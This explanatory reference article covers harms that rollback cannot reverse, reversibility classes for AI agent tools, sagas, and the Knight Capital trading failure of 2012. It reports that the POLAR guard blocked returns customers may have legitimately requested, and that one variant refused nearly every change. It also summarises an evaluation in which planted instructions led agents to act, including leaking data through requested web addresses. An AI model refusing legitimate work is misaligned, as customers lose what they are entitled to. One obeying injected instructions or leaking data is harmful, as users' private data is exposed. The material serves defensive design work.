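# Software failures that rollback cannot undo

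## What rollback does and what operations practice assumes

Rollback means returning software, configuration or data to an earlier version or state. It is the usual first response when a change to a running computer system goes wrong. Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its website and the product pages stop loading. An engineer restores the previous version, and the pages load again within minutes. The shop has lost some sales, but there is nothing left to fix. Now suppose the new version charges some customers twice instead. Rolling back stops the double charging, but the extra payments have already gone through the bank, and restoring the old software doesn't reverse them. Somebody has to work out which customers paid twice and refund them.

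The extra payment is an external effect, meaning a result outside the system's own records. Other examples are an email that someone has read and a trade that two parties have completed. Operations teams, the people who keep software running, have become very good at restoring systems to working order. Their methods explain why rollback succeeds so often and what has to be true for it to be enough.

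### How site reliability engineering handles failure

Much of current practice comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), an approach to running large internet services that began at Google more than two decades ago. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) describes it at book length. The approach starts from the expectation that software will fail. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of that book, argues that perfect reliability is the wrong goal, because a further increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before it and users mostly can't tell the difference. Someone whose smartphone works 99% of the time will not notice whether the service behind it works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. So a team picks a reliability target and tries to exceed it, but not by much.

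The error budget is the gap between a service's availability target and 100%. A target of 99.9% leaves a budget of 0.1%, which Murphy and colleagues calculate as 43.2 minutes of downtime in thirty days. Under the rules in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, developers may keep launching new features while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, they freeze all changes except urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever is causing the errors, until the service regains some of its budget or the period resets. Developers want to ship quickly and reliability engineers want stability, and the budget gives them a shared number for deciding between the two.

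Teams also try to make each failure small. Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new software or a new configuration triggers most incidents at the company. As a standard precaution, engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version (the "canary"), compare its error rate with that of the old version, and continue the release only if the two rates are similar. In the chapter's worked example, a defect makes 20% of requests fail. If only 5% of traffic reaches the faulty version, the overall error rate is 1%. For a service with a 99.9% monthly target and steady traffic, the full release would use up the month's allowed errors in about three and a half hours, while the canary would take three days. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a case where engineers skipped this step. They sent a configuration change to all of YouTube at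 once, fairly sure that it was harmless, and it crippled the service for 13 minutes.

When a release causes problems, the rule is to roll back first and diagnose afterward. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains that an engineer who writes a patch under pressure from managers and users is likely to make mistakes, and that Google has repeatedly seen hasty patches miss the original problem or make it worse. Each patch also moves the service further from its last known-good version, which people have reason to trust. Google therefore treats rollbacks as normal, and nobody has to defend one. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an engineer whose release passed thorough testing but still took down a critical service. The engineer rolled it back at once, which limited the outage to four minutes, about 9% of a 43.2-minute budget, and an audience of thousands later applauded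 at a company meeting.

After the repair, the team writes a postmortem, which records what happened, what it affected, what caused it and what the team will change to prevent a repeat. Google's postmortems are blameless. The writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for causes in tools and procedures. This is practical as well as kind, because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems.

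### Where the error budget stops measuring

All of this works well for outages but less well for the double charge, because the budget is based on unplanned downtime, usually measured as the share of requests that succeed. Google acknowledges that a failure can cause harm, lost trust or lost revenue, but uses downtime because some of these are very hard to measure. A product page that fails to load uses up a little of the budget, but a duplicate payment may use up none because the server handled both requests without an error.

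The same chapter gives an example of this. In an application that stores people's contacts, one fault occasionally stops profile pictures from appearing, and another occasionally shows one user's private contacts to somebody else. Both could produce the same number of errors. Engineers would hurry to fix the missing pictures with the service still running. For the exposed contacts, Google thinks it appropriate to shut the whole service down during debugging and clean-up, which means deliberately spending the budget to prevent a kind of harm that the budget does not record.

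A less dramatic case comes from cron, a utility that starts jobs at set times. A machine can crash after it has told a job to start but before it has recorded that the job ran. Its replacement must then risk either skipping the job or running it twice. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* explains that Google leans towards skipping. The owner of a skipped job can notice and run it late, but if the job sends a newsletter to a large mailing list, undoing a second run may be "entirely impossible". Davidovič and Guliani's *Reliable Cron across the Planet* says it is better to launch nothing for a while than to launch the same job ten times. Payroll is harder, because a company can't skip it or safely run it twice. Although Google calls rollbacks normal, here it puts considerable work into never needing one. It gives every launch a unique name in advance, including its scheduled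 time, so that the replacement machine can look up whether that run has already happened.

### Gray's three kinds of action

Database researchers had terms for this difference long before SRE existed. A transaction is a group of actions, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another, that must either all take effect or all leave no trace. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray, then at the computer maker Tandem, divided the actions inside a transaction by what the system must do if the transaction fails partway.

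Unprotected actions need no repair. Gray's example is writing to a temporary file, whose contents don't matter afterwards. Protected actions, such as ordinary database writes, are ones the system can and must undo. Real actions are ones that nobody can undo once they have happened. Gray's examples are operations on physical devices, cash dispensers and airplane wings. After a cash dispenser pays out, the bank's computer can correct the account balance but can't retrieve the banknotes.

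Protected actions are simple to undo. Before the system changes a value, it writes the old and new values to a log. To undo the transaction, it works backward through the log and restores the old values. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth and followed back out, though following it back did not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

The system records a real action but does not perform it until the transaction commits, which is the moment when an action takes lasting effect or becomes visible outside the system. The machine pays out the cash only after the commit. Gray counts the commit itself as a real action. A database write is freely reversible only until its transaction commits. After that, other people and programs may have relied on it, and the only legitimate way to change its effects is to run another transaction. If an employer has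 underpaid someone, for example, it makes another payment for the difference. Gray calls this a compensating transaction and traces the idea to bookkeeping, where accountants correct an entry by adding a new one and never alter the original.

Compensation gets harder when other organisations are involved. Gray imagines a travel agent who has booked flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. Although the customer thinks of the bookings as one trip, each company treats its own as a finished deal, so the agent can't reverse them alone and has to cancel with each company. Gray proposes that the system record, as each step completes, which later action would offset it, so that a list is ready if the trip is cancelled. He acknowledges that an entry may sometimes be only a message asking a human for help. He also points out that outsiders can see the early bookings before the whole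 arrangement is final, so a hotel might have turned another guest away by the time the cancellation arrives.

Even inside a computer, it can be hard to find everything a mistake has affected. Gray describes a proposal by Davies and Bjork for a system that would record which transactions had used which data, so that a correction could be carried through to every result that depended on the error. Graham Wood of the University of Newcastle then showed that these records grow exponentially. Finding what a mistake has affected seems unlikely to get easier once the results have left the computer.

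### Reverting code, restoring data and repairing harm

People often say they have "rolled back" an incident when they have done only one of three separate jobs. Fixing the double charge requires at least two of them.

Reverting code changes which program runs from now on, but it doesn't undo what the faulty program has already written, and sometimes that gets in the way of the revert itself. Hilton describes a release that needs a new database column. The team installs the new program, changes the database, finds a bug and wants the old program back, but nobody has tested the old program with the new column. Hilton's remedy is to add an intermediate release. If the current program is version *v*, the team first releases *v*+1, which is identical except that it can handle the new column. The team then changes the database, and finally releases *v*+2, which has the new features. If *v*+2 turns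 out to be faulty, the team can go back to *v*+1 without changing the database, but this doesn't correct any wrong data that *v*+2 wrote before anyone noticed the fault.

Restoring lost data means rebuilding it from an earlier copy. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a recovery test by whether the data is intact, how long the recovery takes, and the recovery point, which is the moment to which the team can restore the data. Any change made after the recovery point is lost. A restore can also make things worse when a failure has had effects outside the system. If the shop restored its database to its state before the faulty release, the customers would not get their money back. The shop would also lose its records of the extra charges, which it needs to identify the customers to refund.

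Those customers need compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. A refund returns the money but doesn't cover any overdraft fee that a customer's bank charged in the meantime. The shop could pay that fee too if it knew about it. Compensation therefore depends on information and cooperation from outside, and it works only when the harm can be offset. If a newsletter goes out twice, the sender can apologize but can't send anything that offsets the second copy.

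### The recover-and-learn premise

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost about six hours of changes to its database in 2017. In GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the company describes its ideal as an environment where "you can make mistakes but easily and quickly recover from them". Most operations engineers would agree. The ideal rests on what can be called the recover-and-learn premise, the assumption that people can notice, stop and repair failures at bearable cost, and then learn from them. It holds under four conditions. The framing is this reference's own, and it applies to web shops as well as, with less certainty, to AI systems:

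1. Someone notices the failure.
2. A known-good version exists.
3. The harm done before recovery stays within bounds, and compensation can make up for it.
4. Someone remains who can apply the lesson before a worse failure happens.

A release that breaks everything is easy to notice because the error rate jumps. Hilton also mentions a release that fails only for users whose names contain an apostrophe. That fault may not show up in the overall figures until most machines run the new version. A canary can reveal only the differences that the team measures, so a team that watches only for server errors could release the double charge to every customer without seeing a problem in its graphs.

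A known-good version is of little use if the team can't get back to it. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage that lasted longer because the rollback procedures were flawed and nobody had tested them. Hilton suggests that a team which hasn't rolled back for a few weeks should do so for practice. A newer difficulty is the pace of change. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google write that engineering organisations hope to use AI to quadruple the number of code changes. When dozens of changes arrive in quick succession, going back to the last good version may also remove security patches that came after it. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature, or having AI write a narrow fix. This is quite close to the patching that Hilton advised against in 2017, which suggests that whether to roll back first depends on how quickly the code is changing.

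The best evidence that operations practice assumes a limit on harm is Google's own account of why its methods suit the company. *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* draws on interviews with Google staff who had previously worked in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and medical devices. It concludes that Google can use error budgets because, in most of its products, lives are "not directly at risk" when something fails, and that a more conservative approach is justified where people could die. Manufacturing and chemical companies even investigate near misses, to learn from accidents before they happen.

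Learning from a failure requires someone who can still apply the lesson. Writing about web services rarely mentions this requirement, presumably because it is almost always met. After an outage, the company survives and the same engineers write the postmortem. The requirement may not be met if the first serious failure ruins the organisation, or if the next one happens before the fix is in place. Google has become less willing to wait for failures to learn from. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on safety engineering that begins with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. The team fixed the problem and wrote a postmortem that the chapter describes as very good. The chapter nevertheless argues for methods that anticipate incidents, partly because a major outage can happen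 without any single component having failed, which leaves no broken part to fix.

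## Deciding in advance whether an action can be undone

Gray's division of actions into unprotected, protected and real ones is only useful if somebody applies it before the action runs. In ordinary software, a programmer can classify the actions once, because the program will send the same kinds of refunds and emails every day. Classifying the actions of an AI agent, which is an AI model that acts through software tools, is harder because the agent chooses its next action as it goes. Its operators may have given it permission to delete files, but they can't tell from that permission whether a deleted file could be recovered.

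### Three tests and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi, in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), propose labelling each tool in advance according to how far its user could reverse a successful call. They set three tests for exact restoration:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the earlier state in full.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person stepping in.
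3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can pass one test and fail the others. An audit log may contain every old value in a customer's record while the agent has no permission to restore them. Deleting a public post can make a website look exactly as it did before, but people who read the post still know what it said.

The tests define one of five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

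| Class | What it means | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | The action passes all three tests | Go ahead, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask first, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects also belong here | Ask every time |
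| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without a person's approval |

A tool with several effects takes the class of its least reversible effect, and an unfamiliar tool starts at R4. Operators can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first, as long as the system confirms that the copy exists before it acts. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure. The classes don't measure severity, so a refundable charge is R2 even if it empties someone's account the day before rent is due.

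*CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that save what they need to undo an action before they take it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies the tables and rows, and it comes with a script that can rebuild them. Nobody could write that script afterward, because the deletion destroys the information it needs. The system discards the copy when the agent's session commits, so the deletion can be undone only until then.

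Even a careful label can be wrong in a particular case. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Whether "close tab" destroys work therefore depends on the page and the browser, and can't be determined from the tool's name.

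### Sagas: pairing each step with a compensation

When a task with several steps fails halfway through, some steps have already been done. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a related database problem, in which a long transaction makes shorter ones wait for the data it ties up. It proposes splitting the long transaction into a sequence of small ones, T1 to Tn, called a saga, and letting other work run between them.

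Each step has its own compensation, C1 to Cn. If all the steps succeed, the system runs T1, T2, …, Tn and the saga is complete. If it stops after Tj, the system works backward:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Suppose a travel program books a hotel and a train, and then the flight booking fails. The program cancels the train and then the hotel. It doesn't need to cancel the flight, because a failed transaction changes nothing. In *SagaLLM* (2025), Chang and Geng apply the same scheme to groups of AI agents, which may otherwise lose track of a hotel booking after the flight booking fails.

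The system will either finish the sequence or run the compensations for the part it finished. This guarantee is weaker than a single transaction's all-or-nothing guarantee. As Salem notes in *Sagas* (2009), each step's effects are visible as soon as it commits, as with the bookings in Gray's travel example. If a loyalty scheme awards points when the hotel booking appears, canceling the booking won't remove the points unless someone has planned for that too.

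The guarantee also doesn't establish that a compensation makes up for the harm. *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) defines a compensating transaction as one that reverses the original "to the extent possible", which can be very little. The website Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the example of a letter mailed to a customer, which the company offsets by calling to ask the customer to ignore it. A saga could make that call as its compensation and finish correctly even though the customer has read the letter.

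Compensations can also fail. In the formal model of *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* (2010), a failed compensation is a catastrophe that ends the whole process. In Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, the system instead records how far the compensation got, tries again, and alerts a human if it keeps failing. Retrying is safe only if running a step twice has the same effect as running it once; otherwise, a retried refund could pay the customer twice.

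Microsoft advises putting irreversible steps after all the important checks. Its *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the pivot. The system can back out by compensating for completed steps until it reaches the pivot, after which it has to keep retrying the remaining steps until they succeed. A designer therefore has to know which steps are irreversible before deciding their order.

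### Restoring a file over a colleague's work

Suppose an agent wrongly edits the first paragraph of a shared document, and a colleague then improves the third. Somebody later notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy saved just before it, which also erases the colleague's improvement. This is the later-writer problem, and it can arise even when the saved copy is perfect.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four small text files. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's later work every time, whether it was in another paragraph or on the same line. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it preserved the colleague's work but left the mistake in place. The third method, a three-way merge, compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the mistake and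 kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

In another test, the agent created a database table, someone else added a row, and the undo procedure deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check comparing it before and after would have passed. With Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the agent saved a version, a colleague saved a newer one, and the undo command then went back one version. This removed the colleague's version from the branch and left the agent's.

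People usually want selective undo. *Baseline* (2025) describes the goal as the result that would have followed if the mistaken operation had never happened but all the later ones had. Sometimes the right undo changes nothing, as when an agent enters a wrong phone number and the customer then supplies a new one, which the system should keep. Later work may also depend on the mistake. If a colleague has calculated a budget from the agent's wrong figure, removing the figure leaves a budget that nobody would have written.

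*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with AI agents that change the software around them. The experiment covered 300 tasks in which a second, valid change followed the one to undo. A full rollback failed by definition because it also discarded the valid change. Two selective methods could keep it, but both did worse when the two changes were in the same part of the system. So anyone applying the three tests for exact restoration also needs to ask who has written to the same place since. Waghmare and Sufi do include protecting later work in their conditions for a defensible claim that an action is restorable.

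### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that have any effect, 115, or 57%, were therefore labelled irreversible. The labels are drafts written with AI help, and the percentage doesn't measure how often agents do irreversible things, since an agent might call one harmless tool a thousand times and never use the rest.

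Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, matching the draft label on 75, giving a higher, stricter rating to 67 and a lower one to six. This wasn't an independent check, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI-suggested ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Still, exact restoration seems to be the claim most in need of testing, because Sufi kept only one of the 31 draft R1 labels but 30 of the 34 draft R4 labels. Part of the disagreement is about the third test. The drafting rules exclude incidental notifications, such as an automatic message about a changed record, while a stricter reader may count anyone who receives one as an outsider who has seen the change.

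The rules were also applied to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in simulated workplaces and customer-service jobs. In 949 of the runs, the test designers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the action responsible could be identified in 29. A rule requiring approval before any change would have paused 18 of the 29 actions, while the paper's session guard would have paused all 29. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

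All 11 extra catches depend on counting a web page request as a way to leak data, which is reasonable because an agent can put private information in the address it requests. If the guard treats those requests as ordinary reading, it catches 18, the same as the simple rule. The guard also didn't reduce interruptions. Across the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have reduced this to 1,087 but caught only nine of the 29.

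The evaluation used recordings and did not rerun the agents with the guard switched on. It counted every later action in a recording, even where a refusal would have changed what followed. It also did not measure prevented harm or whether people would have approved the right requests. The result gives decent support for watching where data can go, but little evidence about whether sorting actions by reversibility makes an agent safer.

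### Other ways to sort and score actions

Zhai, Li and Wang, in *Revisable by Design* (2026), consider a different problem, in which the user changes the request while an agent is halfway through the job. They sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. (Programmers normally use the word more widely, for any action that can be repeated without further effect.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. Compensable actions have an acceptable remedy, such as canceling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much.

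They derive a principle of unavoidable cost from this. If a compensable action conflicts with the user's new request, the agent must compensate for it, however well it plans. If an irreversible action conflicts, the agent can't fully satisfy the request. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the principle is only as reliable as the labels given to actions. A practical remedy is to change the tools or postpone irreversible steps, because even a more capable model can't undo an action such as sending an email.

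Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, compensates, and plans again from there. In tests with simulated tools and 144 runs per method, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.17 for a full restart. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart.

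*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1. A human author writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed and gives each entry a confidence weight, *w*. An exact inverse scores *w*. An action reversible only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee, so a compensation with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855. Actions that use up something irreplaceable, or have an effect outside the system, score 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so nine perfectly reversible steps and one email score 0. The system blocks anything below 0.80.

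Kang and colleagues tested the system with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks. In retail, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213, plausibly because the system kept blocking returns and exchanges that customers may have legitimately requested. Another version of the system accepted only exact inverses. The airline rules contained none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weaker models may do better when something stops them from changing bookings, in which case the reasoning about reversibility adds little.

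The schemes disagree most about actions that reach other people. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, POLAR scores it 0, and *CoAgent* tags external mail as unrecoverable. A correction is probably enough if the email gave the wrong pickup time, but it can't undo the disclosure if the email contained another customer's passport number. A label attached to the tool is the same for both emails, so the stricter label is the safer default.

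### Five actions in a car-rental system

The table below applies Waghmare and Sufi's definitions to an invented car-rental company. Its booking system keeps no history of changes and, at first, no backups.

| Action | Class at first | With a backup | With a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a booking | R0 | R0 | R0 |
| Edit a booking | R3: staff must ask the customer for the old details | R1, if the agent can write the saved details back and no outsider has acted on the edit | R1 until the edit takes effect |
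| Charge a card | R2: a refund at a known cost | R2 | R1 until the charge goes to the bank |
| Email the customer | R4 | R4 | R1 until the email leaves |
| Delete the database | R4 | R3 with a complete, current copy | R1 until the deletion starts |

The backup can restore only the company's own records. It cannot reverse the charge or the email, because their effects are at the bank and in the customer's inbox. Even the edited booking may not belong in R1 if the system automatically texts customers about changes. Under the drafting rules, the text would not affect the label, but a customer who has already rebooked a train to match the new pickup time could reasonably dispute it.

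A ten-minute delay keeps the email in the company's outgoing queue, where the agent can still remove it. Once the email leaves the queue, it is R4 again, so the delay helps only if a person or program checks the message before then.

The database is the hardest case. A copy made just before the deletion lowers the deletion's class to R3, but no further, because customers can't book while the system is offline. A copy from the previous night isn't enough, because the worst effect determines the class and any bookings made that day would be lost for good. If staff start a new, empty database to keep the rental desks open, restoring the old one over it will erase every booking they have taken since.

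## Stopping a system that is still acting: Knight Capital in 2012

In the car-rental examples, the system has finished acting before anyone tries to repair the damage. On August 1, 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had to stop a system that was still buying and selling shares. It traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

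### How an unused function started trading

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, partly on behalf of retail brokers that sent it their customers' orders. Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, filled each customer's order by sending one or more smaller orders to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router could buy them in batches, but something had to count the shares bought so far and stop the buying at 1,000.

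The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which originally had a counter to stop it from sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if Power Peg was switched on, it would keep sending orders even after it had filled the customer's order.

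In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors, due to start on August 1. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused the flag that had once activated it. The flag was a yes-or-no setting included with an order. A "yes" sent the order to the new program if the server had the new code, but still started Power Peg if the server had the old code.

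Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, on a few servers at a time, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes the omission to a deployment script that failed silently, but the SEC's order doesn't mention one. Either way, comparing the software on the eight servers would have revealed the missing code. The staged release gave little protection because the new program hadn't started, so there were presumably no live orders to set off the fault.

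Knight had a warning that morning. From about 8:01 a.m., some orders for the new program that were meant for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send emails that named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

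When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent orders to the market continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Joyce (2012), Knight's chief executive, had told a congressional committee six weeks earlier that the firm typically made about 4 million trades in a day.

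### The rollback that spread the fault

Senior staff noticed at the opening a very large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. Because the account held positions from several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where this one was coming from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause.

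During the search, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Without it, further customer orders carrying the flag activated the Power Peg code still on those servers, so the fault spread from one server to all eight. The SEC's order doesn't state when this rollback happened or estimate how much of the loss it caused.

Rolling back was a reasonable choice, and close to Google's rule of rolling back first and diagnosing afterward. Knight had just installed new software, and the trouble began with the first orders to use it. The release had caused the failure, but undoing it was the wrong move because the problem was on the one server that the release had missed.

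The rollback was dangerous because it changed only the software. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which made the old version start Power Peg. That version had run for years without this problem, but a version is known to be good only under the conditions in which people have seen it work, and Knight's conditions had changed that morning. To go back safely, Knight would also have had to refuse orders for the new program or remove the flag from them.

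*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, calls rollback "a blunt tool" because it may undo more than the defect. In Knight's case, the earlier version was also unsafe. Hilton's intermediate release would have helped. Knight could first have released a version that had no Power Peg code and ignored the flag, confirmed that it was on all eight servers, and only then added the new program. Rolling back the new program would then have restored a version with no dangerous code. A new flag would probably have worked as well, since the old code would not have responded to it. Removing old flags is tedious enough that DoorDash, the delivery company, has tried using AI agents to do it, as *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes.

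Knight should have disconnected the router from the market before any of this, because that would have worked without anyone knowing which server was faulty or why. A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, so five minutes spent investigating with the router connected cost roughly $51 million. The true rate must have varied, since the rollback made the trading worse and part of the loss depended on later sales. Still, the figure explains why the delay confused some securities professionals, who told Bloomberg News that a firm can typically disable a trading program instantly. By contrast, 45 minutes of downtime would only slightly exceed the monthly error budget of a website with a 99.9% availability target.

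The router handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have delayed genuine customer orders, including those that seven servers were processing correctly. A firm that disconnects at every odd reading will lose customers. However, Knight faced much of this disruption anyway, because it told clients that same day to send their orders to other firms (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*).

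### Why most of the trades stood

By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. Stopping the router prevented more trades but didn't reverse these, and Knight couldn't cancel them alone because each involved another party.

Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades under rules on "clearly erroneous" executions. The rules had become stricter after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The exchanges had cancelled trades that were at least 60% away from earlier prices, a cutoff they chose only after the event, and traders complained that they couldn't tell which trades would survive. The SEC (2010) then approved a pilot scheme with thresholds fixed in advance. For stocks without a trading pause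 in force, the thresholds in normal trading hours were:

| Stocks affected within five minutes | Distance from the reference price needed to cancel |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 10% for shares up to $25, 5% from there to $50, 3% above $50 |
| 5 to 19 | 10% |
| 20 or more | 30% |

The reference price is usually the price of the last trade before those under review, though the exchanges can choose another when many stocks are involved. The rules also let exchanges depart from the normal thresholds after some malfunctions of an exchange's own computer systems, but not after a fault at a trading firm.

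Knight's fault affected 154 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied. The exchange reviewed about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. The Trade lists the six and gives the period covered as 9:30 to 10:15. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose above $14. Harley-Davidson fell about 12%, from $43.23 to $37.84, and its trades stood. If the fault had affected only ten stocks, the threshold would have been lower, and a fall of that size from the reference price would have been enough for the exchange to cancel the trades.

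Cancelling a trade can harm someone who has already resold the shares. Suppose a trader bought Harley-Davidson shares from Knight at 9:45 and sold them to someone else a minute later. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the trader has sold shares they no longer own, which is the later-writer problem in a market. Four of the nine commenters on the 2010 rules raised a version of this worry and wanted exchanges to adjust the price and let the trade stand. Adjusting the price would leave everyone holding the shares they expected to hold, but it would shift some of the firm's loss to people who had accepted its prices in good faith.

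Knight asked the SEC for an exemption and didn't get one. Joyce said on television that Knight "would have liked to see more flexibility" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012) because the trades were an error by any definition. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistake across the market, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Her argument seems stronger. Everyone agreed that Knight had made a mistake, but other traders couldn't have known that at the time, and they needed to know whether their trades would count.

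A year later, a faulty upgrade at Goldman Sachs sent out options trades at prices far out of line with the market, and two NYSE options platforms cancelled roughly 80% of the mistaken contracts traded on them, according to Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013). A trading firm seems to have the best chance of cancellation when its mistakes are extreme, but Knight's were mostly moderate.

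Knight's trading also harmed other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading volume. The SEC found that some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. Knight's efforts to close its positions did not compensate the investors who had paid too much or sold for too little.

### Selling the positions and rescuing the firm

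Since the trades stood, Knight had to compensate for them, in the sense used for Gray's transactions, by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. Goff (2012), in *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients*, reported from an unnamed source that Knight turned to Goldman Sachs on August 1 to take over the positions. Knight Capital's *Form 10-K*, its annual report, confirms that the firm exited the entire mistaken position at a pre-tax loss of about $457.6 million. Knight had first estimated the loss at $440 million. The $461.1 million in its third-quarter results includes related costs.

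Knight's purchases and sales added up to a gross position of $6.65 billion, and the $460 million loss was about 6.9% of that. The net position was only about $350 million, less than the loss, so a general fall in share prices can't explain the loss. More likely, Knight's own trading moved prices against it. Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the mistaken buying had pushed up many share prices, and that the losses appeared to come from selling those shares back at lower prices.

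Knight made 4 million trades, averaging about 100 shares each, and lost an average of roughly $115 per trade. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, a single trade would probably be R2, because Knight could reverse its position at a small and fairly predictable cost, but 4 million of them nearly bankrupted the firm. Labeling each action separately can't prevent this kind of loss unless something also limits the total.

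The loss was bigger than the $365 million in cash Knight had reported at the end of June. Some clients stopped sending it orders, and its share price fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days. In a quarterly filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight acknowledged "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business. On August 6, six financial firms paid $400 million for preferred stock convertible into about 73% of Knight's ordinary shares. One of the six, the trading firm GETCO, completed a merger with Knight on July 1, 2013, according to KCG Holdings' *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013).

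Knight was no longer an independent company eleven months after the failure, even though it had recovered quickly by the usual measures of an outage. It had removed the faulty software and was making markets again the day after the failure.

### The limits that Knight lacked

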